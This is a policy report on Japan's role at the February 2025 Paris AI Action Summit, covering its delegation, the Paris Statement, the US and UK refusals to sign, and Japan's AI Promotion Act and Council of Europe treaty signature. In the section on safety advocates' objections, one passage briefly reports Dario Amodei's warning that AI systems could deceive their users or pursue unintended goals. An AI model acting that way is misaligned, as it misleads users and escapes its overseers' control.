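# Japan at the February 2025 Paris AI Action Summit under Prime Minister Ishiba

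## The summit and who represented Japan

France and India co-chaired the AI Action Summit, an international meeting on artificial intelligence (AI), in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. Shigeru Ishiba, then prime minister of Japan, did not attend. Japan sent Hisashi Matsumoto, a parliamentary vice-minister for foreign affairs, and officials. A parliamentary vice-minister is a member of the Diet, Japan's parliament, who holds a political post in a ministry and ranks below the minister and the state minister. Japan endorsed the summit's non-binding "Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet" (the Paris Statement), which the United States and the United Kingdom declined to endorse. On the second day, Japan also signed a Council of Europe treaty on AI and human rights that had opened for signature the previous September (Council of Europe, 2025).

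### The summit series

The Paris summit was the third in a series. The United Kingdom hosted the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, South Korea and the United Kingdom co-hosted the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, and India hosted the fourth meeting, the AI Impact Summit, in Delhi in February 2026. Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs says in *AI Diplomacy* that Japan attended all four to contribute to discussions on international AI governance. The series has no permanent secretariat or charter. Each host sets the agenda, and the name has changed every time.

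*AI Action Summit* (2025), by France's Ministry for Europe and Foreign Affairs, lists the French hosts' three objectives: access to independent, safe and reliable AI for many users, AI that does less environmental damage, and global governance that is both effective and inclusive. Discussion covered five themes: public service AI, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust in AI, and global governance. A steering committee of some 30 countries and international institutions advised on the preparations, and more than 800 people had taken part in working groups since the summer of 2024.

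The summit included one meeting of national leaders and many other events, so a person described as having "spoken at the Paris summit" did not necessarily speak at the leaders' meeting. On 10 February, governments, companies, researchers and civil society groups met in an open forum at the Grand Palais. Heads of state and government held their plenary session on 11 February. More than 100 side events took place the same day, including a business day at Station F, a start-up campus.

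At the Paris summit, safety became one subject among several, though it remained in the first French objective and had a place under the "trust" theme. USISPF's *Paris AI Action Summit* (2025), a briefing from a US-India business association, noted that the word "safety" had gone from the summit's name. The Washington think tank CSIS, in *France's AI Action Summit*, described a move away from an exclusive focus on safety towards "action", meaning the adoption of AI. That contrast is a little too sharp, because the earlier Seoul meeting also covered sustainable development and the use of AI, according to an outline by Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications.

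Japanese officials had much the same view. The fullest Japanese government account of the summit is a slide in *国際動向報告（広島AIプロセス等）* (2025), a report on international developments that staff from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications presented to an expert group on AI governance on 2 December 2025. They wrote that the summit gave the impression that its focus had shifted from "safety" to "opportunity", by which they meant innovation, research and development, and investment. They also noted that US Vice President JD Vance's speech had attracted attention. They did not say whether they thought the shift was good or bad.

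### The Hiroshima AI Process

Japan's main diplomatic asset on AI predates the summit series by several months. In May 2023 Japan held the presidency of the G7, the group of seven large advanced economies, and hosted its leaders in Hiroshima. The leaders called for work on international rules for generative AI, the kind of system that produces text, images or other content. The result was the Hiroshima AI Process. By December 2023 the G7 leaders had endorsed what they called a comprehensive policy framework, with four parts:

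- a report by the OECD, the Paris-based organisation of mostly wealthy economies, on how G7 members understood generative AI;
- guiding principles for everyone involved with AI;
- a code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI systems;
- joint projects, for example research on countering disinformation.

Under the principles, developers should identify, assess and reduce risks before they release a system, and look for vulnerabilities and incidents afterwards. They should share information about what the system can and cannot do, publish their policies for managing risk, invest in security, and work on ways for users to recognise AI-generated content. They should also protect personal data and intellectual property. Companies follow the code voluntarily.

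The Hiroshima AI Process gave Japan something to offer governments outside the G7. In May 2024 Fumio Kishida, Ishiba's predecessor, launched the process's Friends Group at an OECD ministerial meeting. By November 2025 the group had 59 countries and regions, according to Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. They include both countries that refused to sign the Paris Statement, as well as Kenya, Vietnam and Brunei. Joining commits a government to little, so the group's size is better evidence of goodwill towards the process than of changes in how members treat AI companies.

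The Japanese-led Hiroshima process was also part of the summit week in Paris. On 7 February 2025, three days before the main meeting opened, the OECD began full operation of the process's reporting framework, a public questionnaire on how organisations follow the Hiroshima code. It held the launch at its headquarters as a side event of the summit.

### The delegation and its rank

In its December 2025 report, the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications named two members of the Japanese delegation, Matsumoto and Imagawa, followed by "and others" in Japanese. Matsumoto is the politician of the two. The Japanese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Press Releases Archive February 2025* (2025) lists a 12 February release on Matsumoto's attendance at the summit's meetings and a 14 February release on the results of the visit to France.

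The second man is Takuo Imagawa, a senior career official at the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, which handles telecommunications and much of Japan's international work on AI. His English title is "Vice-Minister for Policy Coordination" in New Breeze's *GPAI Tokyo Expert Support Center* (2025), an article in a Japanese telecommunications magazine, but "Vice-Minister for International Affairs" in the ministry's English release of June 2025. Both he and Matsumoto are called "vice-ministers" in English, which can mislead readers because Imagawa is a civil servant and Matsumoto is an elected politician.

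Matsumoto was one of three parliamentary vice-ministers at the Foreign Ministry in February 2025, ranking below two state ministers, Hisayuki Fujii and a colleague named Miyaji, and the foreign minister, Takeshi Iwaya. According to the ministry's list, Matsumoto also attended the national day receptions of Lithuania and Estonia that month, had a working lunch with a Norwegian state secretary, and received trainees from a United Nations institute. Two months earlier, the ministry's *Courtesy call on Parliamentary Vice-Minister Matsumoto by Mr. Leroy* (2024) reported a fifteen-minute meeting with the president of a French regional council. Much of this work was representational, and none of these engagements concerned AI.

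Imagawa was the one with a continuing role in AI governance. Imagawa took part in the Friends Group's first in-person meeting in Tokyo later in February, gave opening remarks at a workshop of the Global Partnership on AI (an intergovernmental forum linked to the OECD) in May, and returned to Paris in June for the OECD's ministerial council, where AI governance was again on the agenda. Matsumoto probably supplied the political rank and Imagawa most of the expertise, though this is an inference.

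Like roughly two-thirds of the governments at the summit, Japan sent someone below the rank of leader. The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications put attendance at about 90 governments and counted leaders from 31 countries, using a broad definition of "leader" that included vice-presidents and China's vice-premier.

Japan looks under-represented compared with its closest partners. Emmanuel Macron hosted and co-chaired the summit for France. USISPF listed Vance for the United States, Prime Minister Justin Trudeau for Canada and Chancellor Olaf Scholz for Germany, so at least four of the other six G7 countries had a president, vice-president or head of government there. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, attended for the European Union. The two largest countries in Asia also sent more senior people than Japan did. Prime Minister Narendra Modi co-chaired for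 India, and Vice Premier Zhang Guoqing attended for China.

Rank also bears on who gets to speak. The ministry named twelve speakers at the leaders' session of 11 February:

| Part of the session | Speakers named by the ministry |
|---|---|
| Opening | Macron (who also closed the session) and Modi |
| Keynotes | Vance, von der Leyen, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres |
| Panels | The prime minister of Finland; the heads of the African Union Commission, the International Energy Agency and the International Telecommunication Union; the chief executives of Google and of the South Korean internet company Naver; and Macron's special envoy for the summit |

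Matsumoto very probably did not speak in the session that drew most of the attention. The list of panellists is incomplete, since it ends with "and others", but the Japanese ministry that wrote it for a Japanese expert group had good reason to mention any Japanese speaker and mentioned none.

### Ishiba's absence

No Japanese official is known to have publicly explained why Ishiba did not attend, and the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications did not address it in its report. Ishiba met President Donald Trump in Washington on 7 February, three days before the summit opened, and the Diet was in session. Either or both could plausibly explain his absence, but this is an inference from the timing.

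Ishiba's absence from Paris had a precedent, as Kishida did not travel to Bletchley Park in 2023 either. The Japan Times (2023) reported that Kishida joined virtually and referred to the G7's statement on the Hiroshima AI Process, while US Vice President Kamala Harris, von der Leyen, Trudeau and Italy's Giorgia Meloni attended. At Seoul, another parliamentary vice-minister, Nishida of the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, sat in the ministers' sessions.

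Japan took a similar approach to later meetings. Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi addressed the leaders' session in Delhi by video in February 2026, according to the Foreign Ministry's *Video Message by Prime Minister TAKAICHI at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026). The government again sent a parliamentary vice-minister for foreign affairs, Yohei Onishi, to the United Nations' first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva that July, according to the ministry's *Parliamentary Vice-Minister for Foreign Affairs ONISHI's attendance at the Global Dialogue* (2026).

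Sending someone of Matsumoto's rank was therefore normal Japanese practice. Paris differs from Bletchley Park and Delhi in that the ministry's account mentions no contribution from the prime minister, not even a recorded one. Japan thus passed up an easy chance to promote the Hiroshima AI Process before 31 national leaders.

Ishiba's absence from Paris is weak evidence that he was indifferent to AI. On 27 and 28 February, about two weeks after the summit, Japan hosted a Friends Group meeting in Tokyo with senior officials from around 40 countries and regions. According to *広島ＡＩプロセス等の国際動向* (2025), a report by the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, Ishiba sent a video message for the opening ceremony. Minoru Kiuchi, a cabinet minister, took part over the two days, and the digital minister, Masaaki Taira, also sent a video. The meeting was about Japan's own initiative, and the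 Japanese line-up was more senior than in Paris. Ishiba did not attend in person even though the meeting was at a hotel in Tokyo, which suggests that distance was not the only constraint on his involvement.

### Japanese participants outside the delegation

Several other Japanese people were connected with the summit, but none represented the government. The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications listed Ito of Sakana AI, a Tokyo AI model developer, and OpenAI's Sam Altman among the business figures present.

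Takaichi's role is the easiest to mistake because she later became prime minister. In February 2025 she was a former minister of economic security with no seat in Ishiba's cabinet. The Boston Global Forum, a private American policy organisation, held a session under the summit's name on how AI might transform government. For that session it published Takaichi (2025), *Statement from Former Japanese Minister of Economic Security Sanae Takaichi*, dated 11 February. The statement backs the forum's idea of "Government 24/7", in which AI helps the state provide services and respond to crises around the clock. It proposes secure data systems that work across government departments, AI design that keeps citizens at the centre of decisions, and international cooperation on digital governance. Its most distinctive argument is that "AI and security are inseparable", because a government that relies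 on AI also takes on new risks, such as cyberattacks on its systems and manipulation of their data.

Whether Takaichi delivered the text in Paris is less clear, although it is written as a speech to a live audience. Another contributor to the session, Yasuhide Nakayama, spoke remotely from Japan. Nakayama is a former state minister of defence who represents the forum in Japan and Taiwan. In *Statement From Former Japanese State Minister Yasuhide NAKAYAMA* (2025), he apologised for his absence and explained that the original plan had been for him to attend with Takaichi, which does not establish that Takaichi travelled.

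The statement should not be quoted as Japan's position in Paris, even though Takaichi, who wrote it, was prime minister a year later. Its content also suggests that it was not the government's position. In it, Takaichi recommended the Global Alliance for Digital Governance for international cooperation and did not mention the Hiroshima AI Process. But when speaking for the government in the video message to Delhi, Takaichi promised to expand the Hiroshima Friends Group.

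## The summit statement: why countries signed or declined

Official records from three governments show that Japan endorsed the Paris Statement. On 11 February 2025, the Élysée, the French president's office, released the *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) with a list of signatories that includes Japan. The Prime Minister of Canada (2025) also published a list that includes Japan. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications named Japan among the statement's supporters in its December 2025 report.

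### The number of signatories

The three records give different totals. The Élysée's first list has 73 numbered entries, but it counts Estonia twice, which leaves 57 countries and 15 organisations, ranging from the United Nations to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Canadian copy and the official French translation, the Élysée's *Déclaration sur une intelligence artificielle durable et inclusive* (2025), contain a revised list. It lists Estonia once, adds Cambodia, and keeps only two of the organisations, the European Union and the African Union Commission.

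Press reports also differ on how many countries signed. The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025) gave a total of 58, and TechCentral.ie's *More than 60 countries sign AI declaration at Paris summit* (2025) gave 61. Climate Action's *Leaders from government business and international organisations* and HRD's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI* gave higher totals.

| Source | Countries | Other bodies | Total |
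|---|---|---|---|
| Élysée, first list | 57 | 15 | 72 |
| Élysée, revised list | 58 | 2 | 60 |
| CSIS | no breakdown | no breakdown | 61 |
| Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications | no breakdown | no breakdown | 62 |
| Climate Action | 61 | 2 | 63 |
| HRD | no breakdown | no breakdown | 64 |

Late signatures probably explain part of the gap between the signatory counts. On the day, the Élysée said more countries could sign in the following hours, according to Reuters. Three more would bring the 58 countries to Climate Action's 61, and the Japanese ministry's 62 "countries and regions" could be those 61 plus the EU. This is guesswork, because none of the higher counts comes with a full list of names. Double counting of EU members doesn't explain the gap, since all 27 are already listed individually among the 58. The safest figure is 58 countries plus the EU and the African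 Union Commission.

### What the signatories agreed

The Paris Statement has six numbered paragraphs. A footnote limits it to "civil applications and use of AI only", so it does not cover military AI. The signatories set out six priorities:

- making AI more accessible, to reduce digital divides;
- ensuring that AI is open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy;
- helping innovation to thrive while avoiding market concentration;
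- encouraging uses of AI that benefit workers and labour markets;
- making AI sustainable for people and the planet;
- strengthening international cooperation on governance.

The statement contains few concrete measures. Nine countries founded a platform and incubator for "public interest AI" to support shared data, open models and technical help for countries that lack them. Japan was not one of the nine, and endorsing the statement did not commit a government to join. Italy made this explicit before the summit by reserving its decision on the platform because too few details were available.

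The signatories noted that an AI summit had discussed energy for the first time, and they welcomed an observatory on AI's energy use with the International Energy Agency, but they set no limits on that use. They also backed a network of observatories to study how AI changes jobs, training and working conditions. The statement briefly mentions market concentration in its priority on innovation but includes no measure to address it.

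The Paris Statement did mention AI safety, although CSIS wrote that the subject seemed to have disappeared from the official summit documents. The signatories praised the Bletchley Park and Seoul summits for advancing cooperation on safety and noted the voluntary commitments companies had made there, but added little of their own. The only specific danger they promised to keep addressing was AI's effect on the integrity of information. They did not mention AI-assisted weapons, cyberattacks or a loss of human control over AI systems.

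Nothing in the statement is enforceable. It has no deadlines, spending pledges or technical thresholds, and no body checks whether governments act on it. The Council of the European Union's *End of Written Procedure* (2025) records the member states' approval of it as an "NBI", or non-binding instrument. Its firmest promise was to start a Global Dialogue on AI Governance and an international scientific panel on AI, both of which UN members had already agreed to in the Global Digital Compact.

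Governments had settled most of the wording before the summit opened. EU members finished voting on 6 February, and the Council of the European Union's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), dated 7 February, is almost the same as the final version. The main change was to the paragraph on governance. In the earlier version, the signatories had "worked towards a mapping of existing areas of AI governance", but in the final one they only took note of discussions in international forums. This made the text vaguer on governance, a subject on which the United Kingdom later called it unclear.

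### The Japanese ministry's summary

Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications reduced the statement to six points for its expert group:

- AI that respects human rights and ethics and is safe, secure and trustworthy;
- building on existing multilateral work, such as the Hiroshima AI Process and that of UN bodies;
- serving the public good, for example through the UN's Sustainable Development Goals;
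- promoting innovation in AI;
- an inclusive approach that involves many stakeholders;
- support for developing countries, to narrow the digital divide.

The Japanese summary is accurate but selective. It omits energy, labour, market concentration and the limit to civil uses, as well as the praise for Bletchley Park and Seoul. In the Paris Statement, Hiroshima comes near the end of a long list of initiatives that the signatories "acknowledged", after several UN texts, the African Union's AI strategy and the work of the OECD. The Japanese summary puts Hiroshima first and uses the verb *fumaeru*, which suggests taking something as a basis.

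### The French and Indian case for a broad text

France and India wanted a text that covered AI's many effects and gave countries without large AI companies a reason to sign too. Abhishek Singh of India's technology ministry and Henri Verdier of the French foreign ministry co-chaired the summit's working group on governance, which brought together 29 states, six international organisations, seven technology companies and ten civil society groups over seven months. Singh and Verdier wrote in *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance* that the group had sought consensus through "a broad lens", taking in technical standards, safety frameworks, ethics guidelines and public policies.

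The Brussels Times reported that Macron argued AI needed "rules" and a "framework of trust", and that Modi spoke up for the Global South. On this view, a narrow agreement on the most advanced systems would leave most governments with little say over a technology that affects their workers, languages and energy supplies.

The approach attracted more signatories than the summits at Bletchley Park and Seoul, where CSIS counted 29 and 11. It also made the statement less precise, because governments with such different interests could agree on a list of priorities more easily than on actions.

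### Vance and the American refusal

Vance gave the American view in his speech to the leaders' session. "I'm not here this morning to talk about AI safety," he said, according to The Spectator's transcript, *Read*. He spoke instead about "AI opportunity", and warned that "excessive regulation" could cripple the industry (Los Angeles Times, *JD Vance rails against ‘excessive’ AI regulation in rebuke to Europe*, 2025).

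Vance's argument was partly about competition. In lmmx's *Transcript of JD Vance remarks at Paris AI Summit* (2025), a machine-corrected version of the whole speech, he argued that restricting AI so early would give an unfair advantage to companies already in the market. When a dominant company asks for safety rules, he said, governments should ask whether the public or the company will benefit. He named the EU's Digital Services Act, which covers online content, and its General Data Protection Regulation, and argued that small firms struggle with the legal costs of the data protection law. He also called for more power stations and chip factories.

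Vance accepted some international cooperation. He wanted a set of international rules that encourages AI "rather than strangles it" (quoted in Nextgov's *Vance calls for more open AI policy at Paris summit*, 2025), and he asked Europeans to be optimistic. Near the end of his speech, he accepted that some safety concerns remained valid, but he thought governments should concentrate on the opportunity.

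Vance did not mention the Paris Statement in the speech that is often treated as the reason the United States declined to sign it, and Reuters reported that Washington gave no immediate explanation. The speech is also a rather weak argument against the statement, because the signatories promised no new regulation and shared his concern about dominant companies. CSIS relayed a more plausible account, in which American officials disliked the emphasis on multilateral bodies and the references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment, all of which recur throughout the text.

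### The British refusal

Britain did not sign the declaration. An official said the government felt it did not "provide enough practical clarity on global governance" or sufficiently address "harder questions around national security", according to LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over ‘opportunity and security’ concerns*. A spokesman denied that Britain was following Washington, saying, "This isn't about the US."

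Ministers kept to this explanation for months. In March, technology minister Feryal Clark told Parliament that Britain had worked hard for wording that balanced opportunity with security (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). When a member of the House of Lords asked in April which words the government had wanted to remove, the minister, Lord Vallance, offered to write to her with the details (Parallel Parliament, 2025). In a July letter, another minister, Twycross (2025), pointed out that Britain had agreed with much of the text and had signed other agreements at the summit, on sustainability and cybersecurity.

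The text supports both British criticisms. Its governance paragraph does not specify which institution should do what, and national security is not mentioned. The limit to civil uses partly explains that omission, but criminals or terrorists could misuse a civilian AI system. Still, it is hard to see how a weak text would have harmed British security, and ministers did not publicly identify wording that would have. The fact-checking charity Full Fact argued in *UK's failure to sign AI Action statement undermines credibility* (2025) that refusing to sign was itself harmful.

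### Objections from safety advocates

Critics concerned with the most serious risks also thought the text too weak. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, which develops Claude, called the summit a "missed opportunity" in a published statement. He expected AI systems to have abilities comparable to those of a new country of highly intelligent people by 2026 or 2027, and almost certainly by 2030. If so, he argued, governments had little time, and the next summit should prioritize keeping democracies ahead in AI, managing its security risks, and preparing for economic disruption.

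On security, Amodei warned that non-state groups could use AI to make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and that AI systems could deceive their users or pursue goals nobody intended. Nearly 100 experts had covered such dangers in a scientific report just before the summit, and at least 16 companies had already committed to safety plans. Amodei wanted governments to enforce the transparency of those plans and help measure the risks, including through independent evaluators, whereas the signatories in Paris had only taken note of voluntary commitments.

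The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group focused on extreme risks, urged countries not to sign. According to CSIS, the institute found the text extremely vague and unambitious.

Anthropic sells AI systems and has an interest in how governments regulate them, but Amodei's description of the gap is correct. His programme would have been hard to include in the statement because he wanted democracies to control the supply of advanced chips and keep their lead over authoritarian states, and China would not have signed that. A text with more on security would probably have had fewer signatories, and France and India chose not to give up signatories for it.

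### Possible reasons for Japan's endorsement

No Japanese official appears to have explained publicly why Japan signed. The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications summarised the statement without giving a reason, so any account of Japan's motives is an inference from the statement itself and from Japan's conduct elsewhere. Other governments said a little more. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, in *Australia signs Paris AI Action Summit statement* (2025), presented the statement as a continuation of the Bletchley Park and Seoul declarations.

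Signing the statement committed Japan to very little. Japan took on no legal duty and did not have to pay for the public interest platform. The signatories also accepted that countries should control their own strategies, which left Japan free to write its own AI law. The United States and the United Kingdom declined even though signing would have committed them to just as little, so the weak commitments explain why Japan could sign more than why it wanted to.

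Japan's ties with France and the rest of the G7 probably encouraged it to sign. Canada, France, Germany and Italy also signed, which put Japan in the majority, but the group was split, so G7 solidarity alone could not determine Japan's decision. It would also have been awkward for Japan to decline the host's statement on the day it signed the Council of Europe treaty in Paris.

The Paris Statement also appealed to Japan because it mentioned Hiroshima, and the ministry's summary suggests that officials valued this. But the statement only included Hiroshima in a list. In the Seoul Declaration of May 2024, eleven signatories including the United States and the United Kingdom had promised to keep supporting the Hiroshima code of conduct in practice. The code already covers risk assessment, so Japanese officials may have had less reason than Amodei to treat the Paris Statement as the place for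 detailed safety measures.

The simplest explanation may be that Japan agreed with the text. In September 2025, at the UN launch of the Global Dialogue that the Paris signatories had backed, senior Japanese diplomat Takeshi Akahori said that Japan had "proactively and constructively engaged" in the negotiations on the dialogue and the scientific panel (*Statement by H.E. Mr. AKAHORI Takeshi, Senior Deputy Minister for Foreign Affairs*, 2025). The risks he named, widening inequality and the spread of misinformation, are close to the two that feature most in the Paris Statement. The speech is indirect evidence because it came seven months after the summit, but agreement with the text fits Japan's long-standing preference for multilateral work on AI better than pure courtesy to France does.

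### China's signature and relations with Washington

Japan and China endorsed the Paris Statement and the United States did not, which can make Japan's choice look like a break with its main ally. There is some evidence that the allies did differ, since Japan supported the UN dialogue and the multilateral language that American officials reportedly objected to. Vance also warned that countries working with authoritarian regimes end up dependent on them.

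Vance's warning, though, was about technology, and his examples were surveillance cameras and 5G equipment. He did not criticise governments for signing a statement alongside China, which the United States had done at Bletchley Park in 2023. The Paris text did not give China access to Japanese technology or commit Japan to any joint project with Beijing.

Australia, Canada, New Zealand, South Korea and every member of the EU signed alongside Japan. If signing was a break with Washington, nearly all of Washington's partners made the same break, with the United Kingdom as the main exception.

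Japan has taken part since 2025 in Pax Silica, an American-led effort among like-minded countries to strengthen AI supply chains. It sent Akahori to the group's second summit, held in Washington in June 2026, according to Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Participation of Senior Deputy Minister AKAHORI in the second "Pax Silica Summit"* (2026). Japan was thus working with the United States on the chips, minerals and energy that AI needs while supporting a UN process on how to govern it.

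## How signing fits a policy of promotion first

Ishiba's government was working out its own AI policy at the time of the summit. On 4 February 2025, six days before the Paris meeting opened, the Cabinet Office released the interim report of its AI Policy Study Group, an expert committee on promoting and regulating AI. On 11 February, Japan signed the Framework Convention, the Council of Europe's treaty on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The government sent an AI bill to the Diet later that month, and the Diet passed it in May as the AI Promotion Act.

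### From planned regulation to a promotion law

A year earlier, Japan had seemed likely to regulate the most powerful AI systems. CSIS's *New Government Policy Shows Japan Favors a Light Touch for AI Regulation*, by Hiroki Habuka, a Kyoto University law professor and former government official, traced the later move toward lighter regulation. In February 2024 the ruling Liberal Democratic Party published a concept paper, and in May the Cabinet Office's AI strategy team published a white paper. Both recommended new rules for large foundation models, the general-purpose systems that companies adapt to many tasks.

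The study group dropped that idea. It preferred to rely on each sector's existing laws and on voluntary measures by companies, while the government watched for new risks. It also proposed a law to set up a central government body and help it collect information, without legal sanctions. If Japan later decided to regulate, the group wanted it to judge systems by their actual risk, not their size.

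Habuka gave several reasons for the retreat. Experts could not yet assess the safety of advanced models well, and Trump had repealed his predecessor's executive order on AI on his first day back in office. The Liberal Democrats had lost their majority in the October 2024 election, which made ambitious bills hard to pass. The report came out before the summit, so Japan had already chosen a light approach when Vance argued for one in Paris.

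Ishiba left room for firmer AI regulation. After the Chinese company DeepSeek drew wide attention in January 2025 with a cheap and capable AI model, members of the Diet objected that the model described the Senkaku Islands, which both Japan and China claim, as Chinese. According to CSIS, Ishiba replied that the government would speed up work on a law under which it would first issue guidance, then take stronger measures if that failed.

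The bill was already before the Diet when CSIS announced a 21 March discussion of it in *Unpacking Japan's AI Policy with Hiroki Habuka* (2025). The Diet approved it on 28 May, and most of its provisions took effect on 4 June, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding Japan’s AI Promotion Act*. The remaining provisions followed on 1 September, the day the government set up the Act's headquarters.

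### How the AI Promotion Act works

The government wants Japan to be "the world's easiest country in which to develop and use AI". The slogan, translated here, is on slides by Minoru Kiuchi, the minister for science and technology policy, dated 30 July 2025. Kiuchi also used the slides to explain why a law meant to promote AI deals with risk. Many people in Japan were anxious about AI, and the country lagged behind others in developing and using it. On this reasoning, people will use AI more if they trust it, so some attention to safety helps promote AI.

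The Act has four basic principles. Japan should:

- keep its ability to develop AI and become more competitive, because AI matters to both the economy and national security;
- promote AI at every stage, from basic research to everyday use;
- ensure transparency, so that people develop and use AI properly;
- take a leading role in international cooperation.

The AI Strategic Headquarters puts these principles into practice. The prime minister chairs it, every cabinet minister is a member, and it can ask other government bodies to cooperate. It drafts a basic plan for the cabinet to adopt. The government also has to write guidelines that match international norms. The study group had specified that these guidelines should follow the Hiroshima AI Process, a set of voluntary rules that Japan had first promoted abroad.

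The state's powers over companies are mostly limited to gathering information and giving advice. Officials collect information on AI, study cases in which its misuse has harmed people's rights or interests, and can then give businesses guidance, advice or information. In CSIS's *Japan’s Agile AI Governance in Action*, Habuka compared the arrangement to a management cycle of planning, acting, checking and improving, in which the government can revise its laws and guidelines as it learns.

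Businesses are supposed to cooperate. Kiuchi's slides list this as a duty, whereas Habuka described it as a legally non-binding duty to make an effort, or a request. The practical difference is small because the Act has no fines. If a company's recruitment software unfairly rejected older applicants, the government could study the case and advise the company to change the software, but it could not fine the company under the Act for ignoring the advice. After an investigation, the government can also take "other necessary measures", the closest the Act comes to the stronger measures Ishiba had mentioned.

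Companies can still face penalties under other laws that apply to AI, including those on personal data, copyright and consumer protection (Oh-Ebashi, 2025). The main difference from the European Union is that, under the EU's AI Act, providers of high-risk systems can be punished for failing to manage risks or keep technical documents, even if nobody is hurt. Japan's guidelines for business recommend many of the same steps, but Habuka explains that the authorities there generally act only after a harmful outcome has broken an existing law.

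### Signing the Framework Convention

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 countries, separate from the European Union. Japan is one of its five observers and took part in the treaty negotiations, which began in April 2022. The organisation's Committee of Ministers adopted the text in May 2024, and governments could sign it from 5 September. The Council of Europe calls it the first legally binding international treaty meant to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

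Japan and Canada signed at the Council of Europe's Paris office at 13:00 on 11 February 2025, joining eleven earlier signatories. They signed just before a workshop on Africa's part in AI governance, one of the summit's side events. The Council of Europe's *African engagement in global AI governance* (2025), the programme for the event, lists a five-minute statement by Matsumoto but does not name who would sign for Japan. Matsumoto very probably signed, since he was the senior politician in the delegation and was due to speak minutes later.

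The treaty and the Paris Statement divide countries differently:

| Government | Paris Statement | Framework Convention |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | Endorsed | Signed February 2025 |
| Canada | Endorsed | Signed February 2025 |
| European Union | Endorsed | Signed September 2024, ratified May 2026 |
| United States | Declined | Signed September 2024 |
| United Kingdom | Declined | Signed September 2024 |
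| Australia | Endorsed | Not signed |
| China | Endorsed | Not signed |
| India | Endorsed | Not signed |

On the day Japan endorsed a statement that the United States rejected, it also signed a treaty that the United States had signed five months earlier. Joe Biden's administration had signed the treaty, so the change of government helps to explain why the United States supported one and not the other. It does not explain the United Kingdom's position, since the same Labour government signed the treaty and declined the statement.

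Until the treaty enters into force, only Council of Europe members, the European Union and the other governments that negotiated it can sign. China and India did not take part in the negotiations, so their absence from the treaty is little evidence of their views. Australia did take part and could have signed.

### How a binding treaty leaves room for a light law

The treaty treats public bodies and private companies differently, as Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs explained in a one-page summary in April 2025. The treaty's rules apply directly to public bodies and to private firms acting for them. For all other private activity, a government must deal with the risks either by applying the treaty's principles and obligations to companies or by taking "other appropriate measures". It must state its choice in a formal declaration.

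The treaty would apply directly to a welfare office that used AI to decide who received benefits, and to a contractor that ran the system for it, but not to a bank that used AI to judge loan applications. Japan would still have to address the risk that the bank treated applicants unfairly, but it could do so through its existing financial regulation and voluntary guidelines for business.

According to the treaty's explanatory report (Council of Europe, 2024), voluntary measures can be enough for the private sector. The obligation to address private-sector risks is binding, but it "does not necessarily require additional legislation". The drafters expected governments that chose voluntary measures to develop their approach over time. The report is a guide to the treaty, not an authoritative interpretation, so a future meeting of the treaty's members could take a stricter view.

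Governments have already used both options. When Norway signed, it declared that it would apply the treaty's principles and obligations to private companies. Ukraine chose to take other appropriate measures. The European Union will apply the treaty's terms to companies through its AI Act, and in *Council Decision (EU) 2026/1080* (Council of the European Union, 2026), the member states noted that the two texts largely cover the same ground. Japan had made no declaration by October 2026 and does not have to make one until it ratifies. Given the AI Promotion Act, it seems likely to choose Ukraine's option.

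The treaty would probably require more of the Japanese state than of Japanese companies. Public bodies would have to assess AI's risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and take proportionate measures to address them. Japan would have to give people whose rights an AI system had violated access to relevant records and a way to complain to an authority. It would also have to set up or designate an impartial oversight mechanism with enough powers, expertise and money. The treaty does not cover national defence, and governments need not apply it to activities that protect national security.

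Japan has some of this in place. Its guidelines on generative AI in government call for a chief AI officer in each ministry and agency, and a board at the Digital Agency advises on high-risk uses. But the treaty also covers local government and non-generative AI. The AI Promotion Act encourages the state to use more AI, so the number of systems the treaty would cover is likely to grow.

### Ratification and entry into force

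Japan had signed but not ratified the treaty as of late 2026, so it was not yet bound by it. As of 23 October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* listed 21 signatories and one ratification, by the European Union. The EU ratified on 15 May (Council of Europe, 2026).

Bosnia and Herzegovina followed on 28 October, according to the Council of Europe's *Recent Changes for Treaties* (2026), and the organisation's list for November shows no further ratification. The treaty needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states. The EU is not a member state, so only Bosnia and Herzegovina counts towards the three. Once both conditions are met, the treaty enters into force on the first day of the month after a three-month wait. Even if three more governments ratified in December 2026,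 it would not be in force before April 2027.

Japan's delay in ratifying is weak evidence of reluctance. The United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Norway had not ratified either, and Japan has been slow with a Council of Europe treaty before. It joined the organisation's 2001 convention on cybercrime only in 2012, according to Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications.

### The case that the two policies are consistent

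Japan's commitments in Paris can fit with its domestic law because neither put enforceable new duties on companies. The Paris Statement is not binding, and the treaty places its obligations on governments. Under the AI Promotion Act, businesses are asked to cooperate but face no penalty if they refuse.

Habuka is the best-known advocate of something close to this view. In his report on the Act for CSIS, he called Japan's position "consistent and stable" while the United States and Europe were changing course. He argued that Japan wants countries with different laws to be able to work together and does not try to export one set of values. It can therefore support shared principles abroad and still leave each government to choose its own rules. Tagui Ichikawa of Hitotsubashi University makes a similar point in CSIS's *Norms in New Technological Domains*, describing the main features of Japanese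 policy as innovation, flexible non-binding rules and compatibility with other countries' systems.

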